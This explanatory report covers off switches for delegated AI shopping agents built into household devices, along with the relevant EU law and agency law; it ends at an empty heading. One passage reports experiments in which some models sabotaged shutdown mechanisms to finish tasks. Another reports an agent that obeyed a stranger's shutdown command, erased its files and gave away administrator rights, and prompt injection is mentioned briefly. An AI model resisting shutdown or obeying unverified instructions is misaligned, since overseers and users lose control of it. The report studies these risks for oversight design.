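# Off switches for AI agents that act for a user, and keeping the device working when they are switched off

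## What an off switch for a delegated AI agent is

A delegated AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with outside effects on a user's behalf, such as placing orders or booking travel, without asking the user to approve each step. An off switch is a control that lets the user stop the agent from acting. A control that only a government or only the supplier (the business that provides the agent) can operate is not an off switch in this sense. Suppliers build some of these agents into household products, and a person who turns off the shopping assistant in a fridge still wants the fridge to keep food cold.

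A hypothetical smart fridge tracks what is on its shelves with a camera and weight sensors. An assistant from a software company other than the fridge's maker compares the stock with the household's shopping list. The household has given the assistant a payment card, accounts at two supermarkets and a limit of €80 a week. When the milk runs low on Tuesday evening, the assistant fills a basket at the cheaper supermarket, pays, and books delivery for Wednesday without anyone in the household stepping in. Meanwhile, the thermostat and compressor keep the food at 4 °C, as they would in a fridge with no internet connection.

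### Agents, chatbots and thermostats

When a user asks a chatbot about milk, it returns text, perhaps a price comparison or a recommended brand, and someone still has to buy the milk. An agent also makes the purchase. *Agentic AI and Consumer Protection* (Busch, 2026) gives buying from online stores, booking flights and switching electricity providers as examples of what agents do. Its working definition, taken from the British government, describes agents as autonomous AI systems that perform several steps in sequence to try to complete a high-level goal, where a step may be browsing the web, sending an email or sending instructions to physical equipment.

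Busch prefers this to the standard textbook definition, under which an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them through actuators. By that definition, the fridge's thermostat is an agent too. Much of the design problem is how to switch off the AI agent and leave the thermostat running.

A delegated shopping agent concludes transactions by itself, with the human out of the loop, within limits the consumer set beforehand. With a "human in the loop", in Busch's terms, the consumer reviews and confirms each transaction, so the agent is not a delegated one. For example, a fridge that sends a phone message asking whether to order milk, and waits for a yes, needs an off switch much less, since ignoring the message already prevents the order.

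For now, most people who shop with AI use it for advice. In a survey that Busch cites, 46% of consumers in the EU already used AI tools to discover products, and 63% used them to compare offers or learn about features. Letting an agent do the buying is newer, though Busch says it is moving quickly from experiment to commercial use. One estimate in the paper is that agents will handle 10% to 20% of e-commerce transactions in 2030, but this is a guess because the market is so new.

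### Free-standing and embedded

*EU Consumer Law and Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2023), an interim report from the European Law Institute, a non-profit that works on European law reform, lists four ways a "digital assistant" might reach a consumer. It could be part of a smart product, a separate application on a phone or computer, a platform feature that buys from traders on that platform, or something home-made or open-source. The report's examples of a smart product are a coffee machine that reorders its own pods and "the apocryphal fridge".

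The institute uses "digital assistant" to mean software that takes steps towards negotiating, concluding or performing a contract. The term covers both traders' and consumers' software, but only consumers' software matters here. It includes programs that follow a fixed rule and learn nothing, such as one in a coffee machine that counts cups and orders more pods after the fortieth.

The design of an off switch depends mainly on whether the agent is built into a physical product. A free-standing agent runs as an app or inside a website, and when the user shuts it down, the phone still makes calls. An embedded assistant is a delegated agent inside a physical product, its host device. The two may share a screen, a processor, a network connection or a user account, and switching off the assistant can damage the host through any of these shared parts. Embedding can also restrict what the assistant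 does while it is on. The European Law Institute expects suppliers to fix some settings in advance, particularly in smart products, for instance by limiting which traders the assistant may buy from.

### Two contracts for one carton of milk

The European Law Institute separates two contracts, and an off switch affects them differently. Contract 1 is between the supplier and the user and covers the assistant. The household entered into it by accepting the software company's terms on the fridge's screen. Contract 2 is between the user and a trader, here the supermarket, and covers the milk. The assistant makes a new Contract 2 every time it orders, so a household with one Contract 1 may have fifty Contract 2s in a year.

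Suppose the camera misreads a full shelf as empty and the assistant orders forty litres of milk. Under the institute's approach, the assistant's actions legally count as the user's own, so the contract is between the user and the supermarket, and the user owes the money. National rules on mistake, which the institute would leave unchanged, might still undo the contract, and consumers also have a right to withdraw from many online purchases. If the assistant's makers had not anticipated such an order, the user has a claim against the supplier under Contract 1, because the assistant was not what that contract promised. The institute admits that such a claim may be hard to pursue in practice. It proposes this allocation only together with controls that leave the user in charge, which it developed into model rules in 2025.

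Using the off switch prevents any new Contract 2, but it doesn't end Contract 1 or any existing Contract 2. An order that the supermarket has already accepted stays binding until someone cancels it, and if Contract 1 carries a monthly fee, that fee is still due.

### Deactivation and the controls that resemble it

Deactivation means that once the user switches the agent off, it takes no further action until the user turns it on again. A setting that only silences the agent's notifications is not deactivation, because the agent keeps placing orders. A setting that a timer, a software update or the supplier can reverse is not deactivation either.

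The European Law Institute proposed three controls in 2023. The user should be able to object to a contract before it becomes binding, for example through a phone alert that leaves a short time to react. The user should also be able to set and review the parameters on which the assistant bases its decisions, and should have a right to suspend or disconnect it. This right combines pausing and switching off, and the institute left its precise scope open, particularly for assistants that are part of physical goods. The fridge's assistant is one of these, so it helps to treat pausing and switching off as separate controls.

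| What the user does | What happens to the ordering | What happens to the fridge |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses one action: rejects Tuesday's basket before the order binds | That order fails; the assistant may fill another basket on Wednesday | Nothing |
| Changes parameters: cuts the weekly limit to €40, or strikes beer off the list | Orders continue within the new limits | Nothing |
| Pauses the assistant for a two-week holiday | Orders resume on the set date without further word from the user | Nothing |
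| Deactivates the assistant with the off switch | Orders stop until the user turns it on again; the list, accounts and card details may remain in storage | Nothing, provided that the maker kept cooling separate |
| Revokes access: blocks the card, or changes a supermarket password | The assistant keeps running and can still order through any access it has left | Nothing |
| Uninstalls the assistant's software | Orders from the fridge stop; to get them back the user must install the software again | Other features fail if they relied on the same software |
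| Does a factory reset | The list and sign-ins disappear; the assistant may start up again, active by default | Temperature and other settings return to their defaults |
| Ends Contract 1 by cancelling the subscription | The supplier no longer owes the service; the software may stay on the fridge | Features that need an account with the supplier may stop |

Revoking access is a useful backup because it works through the bank or the supermarket, even when the assistant's own switch fails. But it is a poor substitute for that switch. The household in the example would have to block a card and close two accounts, and if it forgot one account with stored credit, the milk deliveries would continue.

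Unplugging the fridge is worse. It immediately stops the cooling, which the user wants to keep, and may not stop the ordering, which they want to end. The part of the assistant that places orders may well run on the supplier's servers, and if it does, Tuesday's order can still go out while the fridge has no power.

Stopping also takes time. Suppose the camera fails at 14:00 and the assistant starts buying. The user sees an alert from the bank at 14:20, finds the right menu and presses "off" at 14:24, and the command takes effect on the supplier's server at 14:25. The stop delay is the time from when something goes wrong until the agent stops acting. Here it is twenty-five minutes, although the switch itself took only one. A pending action is one that the agent has started but not finished when the stop comes, such as an order that the assistant sent at 14:23 and the supermarket has not yet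 confirmed.

A system should also be safe once stopped, meaning that stopping it causes no new harm. This is usually easy for grocery ordering, because a missed order does little damage. It is harder for cooling, because a stopped compressor is dangerous if the household keeps insulin in the fridge.

### Core function and bricking

The core function of a host device is what people buy it to do that it can also do without the assistant. For the fridge, that is cooling. Some buyers also want the fridge to order groceries, and may have paid extra for that, but ordering is not a core function because the fridge can't do it without the assistant.

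The second condition, "can do without the assistant", is best read as referring to what a device of that kind can do when properly designed, not only what the product can do as it left the factory. Otherwise, a maker could shrink a fridge's core function by routing the temperature control through the assistant and then pointing out that the fridge cannot cool without it. Fridges kept food cold for decades before they were connected to the internet, so cooling qualifies however the maker arranged the software.

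Bricking means making a device wholly or largely unusable through software, a setting or the loss of a service, while its hardware stays intact. If the fridge's control board will not start the compressor until it has reached the assistant's server, switching off the assistant bricks the fridge. A fridge with a burnt-out compressor has simply broken down, because its hardware has failed. It is not a fault when the ordering stops after deactivation, because the user asked for that.

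Switching off an assistant can impair a device without bricking it. If a fridge's temperature can only be set in the assistant's app, then with the assistant off, the fridge stays at 4 °C and the user cannot make it colder for fresh fish. Few people would call that fridge largely unusable, but its core function has suffered. A better test of an off switch is therefore whether the device keeps its core function intact, which is a stricter standard than avoiding bricking.

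### The "kill switch" for frontier models

In autumn 2026, politicians in the United States and Britain debated a different control, a "kill switch" for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. In September, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, issued an executive order that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not yet require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Recommendations that followed in November would require companies to have verified protocols for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Britain's government rejected a similar power, arguing that blocking a model inside the country would do little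 if it remained available elsewhere, as summarized in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026).

The operator of a kill switch is whoever has technical control of the relevant chips, network or software, perhaps acting on an official's order. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an explainer from the research centre CSET, notes that the switch might disconnect a single chip or an entire data centre. It is meant to protect against hazardous incidents, such as an agent escaping its test environment. By contrast, the user's off switch lets one household stop one assistant, and protects against unwanted orders like the forty litres of milk.

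If an official orders the shutdown of a model that the fridge's assistant depends on, the assistant stops even though the user hasn't switched it off. The fridge has to keep cooling in that case too.

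## Why the user needs a way to stop the agent at once

Users need a way to stop an agent because they have to answer for what it does. If a household's assistant orders forty litres of milk by mistake, the household owes the supermarket for them. Limits set in advance help, but they don't cover everything that can go wrong, so at least one control has to stop the agent even when the user doesn't know what the fault is.

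### The person who pays needs the control

In its 2023 interim report, the European Law Institute took the position that "all the actions of a digital assistant are attributed to the consumer" who deployed it. This attribution principle is sensible from a supermarket's side, because an order from a household's assistant looks like any other, and the supermarket cannot check whether a camera in the household's kitchen has failed.

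The institute's condition was that suppliers design assistants so that consumers "retain sufficient control over their digital assistants to justify this attribution". Control helps justify it because a household that could have refused an order, changed the settings or switched the assistant off has less reason to complain than one that could only watch. If a household fails to halt an order that it could have halted, the institute would hold it to the contract. The institute wanted lawmakers to frame these controls as a design duty, similar to a product safety rule, for every assistant supplied to consumers.

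American law also binds users to contracts that their electronic agents form, even contracts the users don't know about. *Anumati* (2026), a paper on consent between software agents, points out that this rule is in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute that most states have adopted. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), the Act offers some relief to a person who makes a mistake while dealing with an automated system that gives no reasonable way to correct it. That helps someone who types 40 instead of 4, but it is less clear that it helps someone whose own agent makes the same mistake.

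The institute softened its position in the final model rules, published in May 2025. Article 22 limits attribution when an assistant deviates from reasonable expectations, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI DACC Model Rules Webinar II* (2025). If a legislature adopted that rule, the household might not owe the supermarket for the milk. The household would still want an off switch, because preventing the next order is much easier than disputing it. By the time anyone invokes Article 22, the milk has arrived, the supermarket has taken the money, and the household has to argue about what it could reasonably have expected.

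### Errors that no setting anticipates

Users can prevent many problems by choosing settings beforehand, but only problems that somebody thought of. The household has already capped its spending at €80 a week, and it could also forbid alcohol or restrict the assistant to one supermarket. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* let OpenAI's agent run errands and found that it had spent $31 on a dozen eggs. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) cites this case when discussing erroneous purchases. A weekly spending cap or a shopping list would often not have stopped the purchase, because many households spend more than $31 a week on groceries and many have eggs on their list. A maximum price per egg would have stopped it, but few people would think of setting one.

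Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains why such errors are hard to list. Human agents often do damage through disloyalty, while the problem with AI agents is more often a lack of competence, particularly when a task falls outside their training data. Nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations in advance. Busch describes how outsiders can also cause harm through "prompt injection", planting commands that hijack an agent, for example to make it transfer money. An attacker can look for actions that the settings still allow.

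When the forty litres arrive, the household can't tell whether the camera misread the shelf, someone mistyped the shopping list, or an attacker has taken over the assistant. Each cause needs a different repair, and finding the right one may take days of messages to the supplier. The off switch stops the orders whatever the cause, even when nothing is broken. For example, if the family has gone away for a month and forgotten to pause the deliveries, the assistant may be restocking an empty house exactly as instructed. Any delay in stopping it costs money, because each further order is another contract.

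### Revoking a human agent's authority

The common law calls a person who delegates to an agent the "principal" and gives the principal a right to control the agent. The principal can end the relationship by revoking the agent's authority, as Kolt describes. For example, a family can tell its housekeeper to buy nothing more, though it may still owe her wages. An off switch gives the user of an AI agent much the same power, and it also leaves other obligations in place.

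A housekeeper, however, understands what she hears and could face legal consequences for ignoring it. Under the *Restatement of Agency*, a standard summary of American law in this area, her authority can end even without a message, when she should conclude from the circumstances that the family would no longer want her to act. She wouldn't buy milk if she found the house empty and the furniture gone, whereas the fridge's assistant would detect that there was no milk and order some. A user therefore has to stop an AI agent in situations where a human agent would have stopped on her own.

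Kolt adds that the threat of dismissal, like that of a fine or a ruined reputation, also deters human agents from misbehaving. AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so such threats may have no effect on them. The case for an off switch therefore has to rest on its ability to stop what the agent is doing.

An AI agent may not stop when told to. In *The Law of Stop*, Perez (2026) reviews experiments in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, even when explicitly told to allow the shutdown. These set-ups were artificial, and in a benchmark of realistic, harmless scenarios, resistance to shutdown was among the least common kinds of misbehaviour, at about 16%. Perez still concludes that a stop must rely on controls the agent cannot alter.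 To buy milk, for example, a model can only produce a request, which an ordinary program with access to the household's account carries out. Cutting off that access stops the purchase whatever the model produces.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic about this kind of control. They use agency law as a list of harms to avoid rather than applying it directly to software, and they rely partly on the interfaces between programs to limit what an agent can do. They think such limits are arguably stronger than the discipline the law imposes on a human agent.

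Revocation can also fail because other people don't know about it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, discussed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, a principal can be responsible for acts that an outsider reasonably thinks the agent had permission to perform. A family that dismisses its housekeeper without telling the grocer may have to pay for what she charges to its account the next day. If courts treated software the same way, pressing "off" would not protect a household whose assistant kept sending orders, because the supermarket would have no reason to refuse them.

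In Europe, agency law is at most a model for the off switch. The European Law Institute's interim report states that a digital assistant is not an agent in the legal sense, and the institute's final rules treat it as a tool. At the institute's webinar on the rules, Sophia Tang of Wuhan University doubted that the difference between a tool and an agent was real, because she saw several agent-like features in the rules.

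### Who is entitled to stop an agent

In agency law, the principal may revoke the agent's authority. For AI agents, Perez argues, lawmakers have mostly left open who may stop them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires a stop function in some systems without specifying who may order a stop. Somebody has to settle who may press the button, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts, although the term "kill switch" makes stopping sound like an engineering problem. Perez calls the first of these "interruption authority", meaning who may stop what, under what conditions and against whose objection.

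Perez's simplest case is the red button beside an escalator. Anyone may press it without permission or training, because the danger is easy to see and stopping is generally safe. But control over an AI agent is spread among users, suppliers, cloud services and others, so stopping it at one point may leave it running elsewhere.

Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 recorded incidents of AI harm to find out how often anyone stops a harmful system. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents Perez kept for analysis, the system was not stopped. The sample includes only incidents that someone noticed and recorded, so we can infer little from this figure about AI systems in general. Perez's findings on what was missing are more informative. For economic and informational harms, somebody could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear legal authority to. For physical harms and for agentic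 systems, the technical means of stopping was usually missing. An assistant that wastes a household's money is an agentic system doing economic harm, so its designer should check that someone has both the clear authority and the technical means to stop it.

Ordering groceries is like running the escalator in that anyone can see a fault, such as a delivery of forty litres of milk, and stopping does little damage. By Perez's reasoning, every adult in the household should be able to stop the assistant, even those not named on the account. It makes sense to let only the account holder turn it on again, because that exposes them to new debts.

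A stop that anyone can trigger is open to misuse. Perez recounts a case in which a stranger changed his display name to the owner's and told an agent to shut down. The agent obeyed without checking who he was, and it also erased its files and handed over its administrator rights. A button on the fridge door mostly avoids this, because the person pressing it has to be in the kitchen. A supplier that accepts stop commands by message needs to check who sent them.

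### Noticing too late

Even a good stop button doesn't help if nobody presses it. In February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and became trapped in the steps. Perez reports that riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. McCluskey died ten days later.

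Those riders could at least see what was happening. A household that has delegated its shopping usually isn't watching, because it uses the assistant to avoid having to think about groceries. Perez notes that people's attention fades when they monitor something that rarely needs them, and Kolt expects agents that work at superhuman speed and scale to be costly to monitor.

An off switch will therefore seldom prevent the first bad order, but it can prevent later ones. Suppose the assistant buys €48 worth of unwanted milk every week and the household reacts only after the third delivery, when it has lost €144. Without a switch, it would lose another €48 each week until the supplier found the fault or the household managed to close its accounts. This argument holds only for errors that repeat at a pace people can follow. With an agent that can liquidate an investment portfolio in seconds, the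 user would have to rely almost entirely on limits set beforehand.

Software can help the user notice when an agent is going wrong. Perez cites an experiment on agents that commit violations after a series of small steps, each of which seems sensible. A simple monitor flagged about 95% of the violations, on average nearly four steps before they happened. A supplier could send such warnings to the user's phone and let the user decide whether to stop the agent.

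### Losses from stopping

Stopping an agent can itself do damage. Kolt warns that terminating an AI agent may be "costly or impractical" in a high-stakes setting, where doing so would cause large economic losses. A household can lose money too. If a travel-booking agent has bought non-refundable flights but not yet booked the hotel, stopping it may leave the traveller worse off than letting it finish.

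Older technologies have the same problem. Perez points out that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, and that abruptly shutting down a chemical plant can cause the chemical release that the shutdown was meant to prevent. Regulators kept shutdowns but required plants to carry them out safely, with trained operators taking the steps in the right order.

Something similar should work for a household agent. The supplier can show the user what a stop will leave unfinished, in a message such as "flight booked, hotel not booked" that takes a second to read. The person pressing the switch usually bears the loss, and can decide whether stopping is worth it. But if a daughter switches off an assistant that reorders her father's insulin, the risk is his, and the supplier should make sure he hears about it straight away.

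### The off switch as an excuse

A supplier might take less care over an assistant that the user can always turn off, and then blame the user for leaving it on. In an article that Perez draws on, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price use the term "liability sponge" for a person who absorbs the blame for a machine without really controlling it. Perez also cites Ben Green's study of forty-one policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Green concluded that the policies legitimize the algorithms by relying on a check that people cannot perform.

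The institute's 2023 position is open to criticism because it would bind consumers who fail to halt a contract within a brief window. If the window opens at three in the morning, most households will miss it.

The best reply is to keep the power to stop an agent separate from who finally pays for its mistakes. If the assistant was faulty, the household's claim against the supplier should not shrink because the household could have switched it off. Article 22 goes further, since it can free the user from the contract with the trader, which leaves someone else to bear the loss. Tang worried about fairness to traders and thought some of the liability rules might burden suppliers too heavily. Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission likewise cautioned that parts of the model rules might go too far and undermine innovation.

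The objection does show a limit to the argument from attribution. If it is fair to make the user bear a loss because the user controls the agent, it is not fair when the user cannot find the off switch or when the switch takes effect an hour late. A supplier who built such a switch has a weak case for passing the loss on to the user.

### Whether automatic limits do better

An automatic limit doesn't need anyone to act, so unlike a switch, it works while the household is asleep or on holiday. The simplest is a spending cap. For agents that buy without human approval, Busch also suggests "circuit-breakers", which would require renewed confirmation from a human for transactions above a certain value or for certain categories of product.

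Software can also watch for a pattern of misbehaviour and shut the agent off. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes one such program. ServiceNow sells workflow software to businesses, which set up "triggers" that start an AI agent when a record, such as a report of a technical fault, meets some condition. If the condition is badly written, the agent may start repeatedly on the same record, and the customer pays each time. The program reviews the log once a day and, by default, looks for 25 or more records on which the trigger has fired five times within 24 hours. It sends a warning email on the first day it finds this pattern and a stronger one on the second. On the third consecutive day, it disables the trigger if the customer has selected "enforce" mode, but the default mode only sends emails.

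On those settings, a runaway agent starts at least 375 times (25 × 5 × 3) before the switch disables its trigger. That may be acceptable for a feature meant to prevent pointless charges, and customers can change the thresholds, but a household would not want to wait three days for the agent to stop.

The table below compares these controls for the fridge, assuming that milk costs €1.20 a litre, the cap works as intended, and the household must confirm any order above €50. It uses ServiceNow's default thresholds in enforce mode and counts each grocery item as one record.

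| Failure | Cap of €80 a week | Confirmation above €50 | ServiceNow's automatic switch | Off switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One order of forty litres of milk, for €48 | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it, as the trigger fired only once | Usually too late for this order, but prevents a repeat |
| One order of luxury food for €300 | Blocks it | Asks the user first | Misses it | Usually too late for this order, but prevents a repeat |
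| Two litres of milk, five times a day | Blocks it on the seventh day, then allows it again the next week | Misses it | Misses it, as only one item repeats | Stops it once someone notices |
| Thirty different items at €2 each, ordered separately five times a day | Blocks it on the first day | Misses it, as each order is small | Disables the trigger after three days | Stops it once someone notices |
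| The usual groceries, sent to an empty house | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Stops it once someone remembers |

The cap works well because it limits the loss even if nobody is paying attention. But it should be enforced outside the assistant, for instance by the bank as a card limit, because a fault that makes the assistant overspend can also make it ignore a cap it is supposed to enforce itself. Busch mentions agents that exceed a spending limit through a malfunction or hallucination, and notes that EU consumer law gives little guidance on who should then bear the loss.

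Confirmation works well for rare, expensive purchases. But to catch the forty litres, the household would have to lower the threshold below €48, and it might then have to approve most of its weekly shops by hand, which is the chore it wanted to delegate.

The automatic controls don't help with the empty house, because each order is normal and only a person knows that the family has left. A sensible design therefore uses both automatic controls and an off switch. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says I Agree, Who's Consenting* names budgets, lists of permitted actions or traders, and a kill switch together for the most autonomous agents. The household could lose €80 a week for as long as the fault lasted if it had only a cap, and far more before anyone looked at the bank statement if it had only an off switch.

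## Which rules require an off switch

None of the laws discussed below gives a household a general right to an off switch for its shopping assistant. The European Law Institute's model rules come closest to requiring one, but they are not binding. Some binding laws require stop functions in related cases, such as high-risk AI systems and automated data-sharing agreements. Others let a user halt a payment or withdraw from a purchase.

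The rules that apply depend first on where the supplier sells the product. EU law covers a fridge that an American company sells in Germany, but not one that it sells only in Ohio. The rules also depend on whether the user is a consumer or a business, whether the law classes the AI system as high-risk, and whether the assistant is part of a physical product. In the running example, the members of the household are consumers in Germany, and their assistant is built into a physical product and is very unlikely to count as high-risk.

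### The European Law Institute's model rules

The European Law Institute adopted its rules on digital assistants on 15 April 2025 and published them the following month. They contain 25 articles with commentaries, according to *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025). Their five chapters cover general principles, the design of assistants, the contract under which a consumer obtains one, the contracts that the assistant then makes, and the supplier's liability to third parties. A business's obligations vary with its size.

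These model rules are not law, so no regulator can fine a supplier for ignoring them. They would bind a supplier only if a legislature enacted them or the supplier wrote them into its contracts. Christian Twigg-Flesner, one of the four academics who led the drafting, said he hoped legislators around the world would use them to upgrade their consumer laws. The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* records that the European Commission and the consumer organisation BEUC had observers on the project, though observers don't have to agree with the result.

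In 2023, the European Law Institute proposed a right to suspend or disconnect an assistant. Article 6 of the final rules covers the consumer's control over the assistant. Marie Jull Sørensen, one of the drafters, explained at the institute's webinar in June 2025 that a supplier must build in either a confirmation model or an objection model, or allow consumers to "opt out entirely".

Under the confirmation model, the fridge's assistant fills a basket and waits for approval. Under the objection model, it announces the order and places it unless someone objects in time. Both models deal with one order at a time, so neither is an off switch.

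"Opt out entirely" has two possible meanings. It may mean that the consumer can stop using the assistant for contracts, which would amount to deactivation. Or it may mean that the consumer can waive the confirmations and objections, which would make a separate off switch more necessary. A designer who wants to satisfy both readings should provide one control for individual orders and another that stops all of them.

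The institute places these demands on the product's design because the user makes their decision before the agent acts. Consumer law traditionally concentrates on the moment when a person agrees to buy something, but a delegated agent may make the purchase with no person present. Busch, who also helped draft the rules, describes a shift of attention towards the moment when the user configures the agent. The model rules therefore combine design requirements with rights that the consumer can use afterwards. An off switch needs both, since a right to stop the assistant is of little use if the supplier never built a way to do it.

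The rules apply to a fridge with a built-in assistant. Sørensen noted that the contract for supplying an assistant may concern one embedded in a physical product. The rules cover only consumers, so they would not apply if an employer bought the same fridge for an office kitchen.

### High-risk systems under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains the best-known legal requirement for a stop button. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk systems (the companies that develop them or put their name on them) to make human oversight possible. Under paragraph 4(e), the people overseeing the system must be able to intervene or interrupt it through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

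That last phrase matters for physical devices, because a stop function that cut power to a compressor and let medicine spoil would not satisfy this provision, even though it would meet the ordinary meaning of "stop". The paragraph also applies only as far as is appropriate and proportionate, so it doesn't require the same stop button on every product.

Most shopping assistants fall outside Article 14 because they are not high-risk. The Act classifies systems as high-risk in two ways, one of which is a list of sensitive uses in Annex III. The list includes recruitment, exam marking, credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not buying groceries or booking hotels.

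Some consumer agents come close to the listed uses but don't fall under them. The Regulatory Review's *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers* describes a hypothetical person who wakes up to find that an agent has switched their car insurer overnight. Car insurance is not on the list. Even for health insurance, the Act applies to the system that assesses the customer's risk or sets the price. That system normally belongs to the insurer, while the customer's own agent only compares offers and picks one.

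The other way an AI system can be high-risk is through product safety law. The system must be a safety component of certain regulated products, or itself be such a product, and the law must require an outside body to assess that product before sale. An assistant that only orders groceries has no safety function. If the maker let the same software run the compressor, it would be harder to say whether it had one. But makers of ordinary household fridges can generally assess their own products, so the software would generally still not be high-risk under this test.

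Even if a household's assistant were high-risk, the Act would not plainly entitle the family to use its stop function. The provider would have to build one, but Article 14 gives it to the people who oversee the system for its "deployer". The Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, such as a family ordering its own groceries.

The duty doesn't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, postponed it, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

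The Act requires much less of an ordinary assistant. A supplier must tell people that they are interacting with AI, which Tech Policy Press calls a simple transparency duty. The Act also prohibits some forms of manipulation by AI, though Busch finds that provision vague and notes that it has not been tested on shopping agents. A supplier could comply with both rules without providing a way to turn the assistant off.

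Older product law also provides little basis for requiring an off switch on an AI agent. EU machinery rules have long required emergency stops on many machines, but they exclude ordinary household appliances, which fall under separate electrical safety rules. Those rules deal with shocks and fires and barely cover an agent's actions, such as buying groceries the user didn't want. Product-security rules add duties for connected devices, mainly to protect them from attack.

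### Smart contracts under the Data Act

Article 36 of the EU's Data Act seems closer to the problem. It covers smart contracts, which are programs that automatically carry out all or part of an agreement and keep a reliable record of the sequence of events. Such a program must have a mechanism to end the continued execution of transactions, and internal functions that can reset or stop it, in particular to "avoid future accidental executions".

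When a faulty camera makes the assistant buy milk every week, it causes repeated accidental executions. But Article 36 covers only smart contracts that carry out agreements to make data available. For example, the household might agree to share the fridge's temperature readings with an energy company, through a program that releases the readings each night and credits the household's account. If that program is a smart contract, it needs a stop mechanism. Article 36 doesn't require one for the assistant that buys the milk, even if it uses the same technology, because buying milk doesn't involve an agreement to make data available.

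The duty falls on the vendor of the application that uses the smart contract. If there is no vendor, it falls on whoever deploys smart contracts for others as a business. Article 36 requires a stop mechanism but doesn't give the household a right to operate it, so a button in the vendor's control room could be enough.

The Data Act has applied since 12 September 2025, but Article 36 may not last. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting it as part of a wider set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The *EU Digital Package Handbook* (2025) describes the changes to the Data Act as major, because they would move parts of two other data laws into the Act. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and it is separate from the amendment that postponed the AI Act's dates. Sellers of smart contracts for data sharing can check the current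 consolidated text to see whether the article still applies.

Deleting it would make little difference to shopping assistants, which it never covered, but would remove one of the few EU legal requirements that an automated transaction system have a working way to stop it.

### Whether existing consumer law is enough

Industry groups argue that Europe already has the rules it needs. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, told the European Commission that existing law already guarantees "transparency and human oversight" where automation is involved, citing EU laws on unfair commercial practices, consumer rights, unfair contract terms, online platforms and data protection. Bitkom, Germany's digital industry association, asked the Commission in *Consultation DFA* (2025) to map existing rules first so that new ones would not overlap.

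There is something to this. A household whose assistant misbehaves has several legal ways to stop parts of what it is doing.

A household can stop an AI shopping assistant's payments through its bank. Under the EU's Payment Services Directive, someone who has agreed to a series of payments can withdraw that consent, and any later payment in the series then counts as unauthorised. The bank has to comply even if the assistant's supplier doesn't respond. But withdrawing consent doesn't stop the assistant from placing orders, and if the supermarket keeps delivering them, the household may owe money for those deliveries.

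EU consumer law gives buyers fourteen days to withdraw from many online contracts, but the right does not apply to goods that deteriorate quickly. A household could therefore send back a coffee machine that its assistant bought by mistake, but not forty litres of fresh milk.

Data protection law may help too. If a supplier relies on the user's consent to process personal data, the user can withdraw that consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. An assistant that cannot read the shopping list or the delivery address will struggle to order anything. However, many suppliers can argue that they need the data to perform their contract with the user, in which case there is no consent to withdraw.

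According to a broader version of the argument in Tech Policy Press, the ordinary law of agency and online contracts already covers AI agents, so a purchase beyond the agent's authority generally doesn't bind the user. Updated EU rules on digital identity could let traders see the limits of an agent's authority. A user's digital wallet could hold a certificate stating, for example, that an agent may spend up to €100 on the user's behalf, and a shop could check it online.

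Such certificates could give a supermarket a reason to refuse an order, which an off switch alone cannot do. The supermarket would check the certificate before each sale and see whether the household had cancelled it. Tech Policy Press cautions that the system depends on legislation and a timetable that were still unsettled in December 2025. It also depends on shops checking the certificate, and they have little reason to do that for a carton of milk.

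Consumer groups disagree that the law is sufficient. DECO (2025), a Portuguese consumer association, argued that contracts made through chatbots or virtual assistants "require specific regulation". It said that consumers too often don't know that a contract has been formed, and that default settings may have nudged or misled them. People who don't know they have a contract won't withdraw consent or call the bank.

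A more technical gap, according to Busch, is that many EU consumer rules assume a person is clicking through a website. For instance, the law requires an online shop to have the buyer explicitly acknowledge the duty to pay, usually by clicking a button. An agent that orders through a direct connection between programs has no button to click, and it is unclear whether the agent can give this acknowledgement for the user. Busch raises the possibility of a "withdrawal API", a standard connection through which an agent could withdraw from a contract, as a person does with a button. This would help undo purchases, but the household would still need another control to prevent new ones.

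For off switches specifically, the industry case is weak. The laws that DIGITALEUROPE lists can punish a supplier who lies about a switch or hides it in a deceptive menu, but none of them clearly requires the supplier to provide one. The household can get much of the same effect by combining its rights against the bank, the supermarket and the supplier, but it has to contact each one separately, which takes far longer than pressing a button.

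Industry has a stronger argument against vague new duties. DIGITALEUROPE warned that some of the ideas the Commission was considering would lead companies to comply defensively, doing more than the law requires because they cannot tell exactly what it requires. A narrow rule, such as "the user can stop all new orders at any time", would avoid much of this problem because a supplier can test whether its product meets it.

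### The Digital Fairness Act

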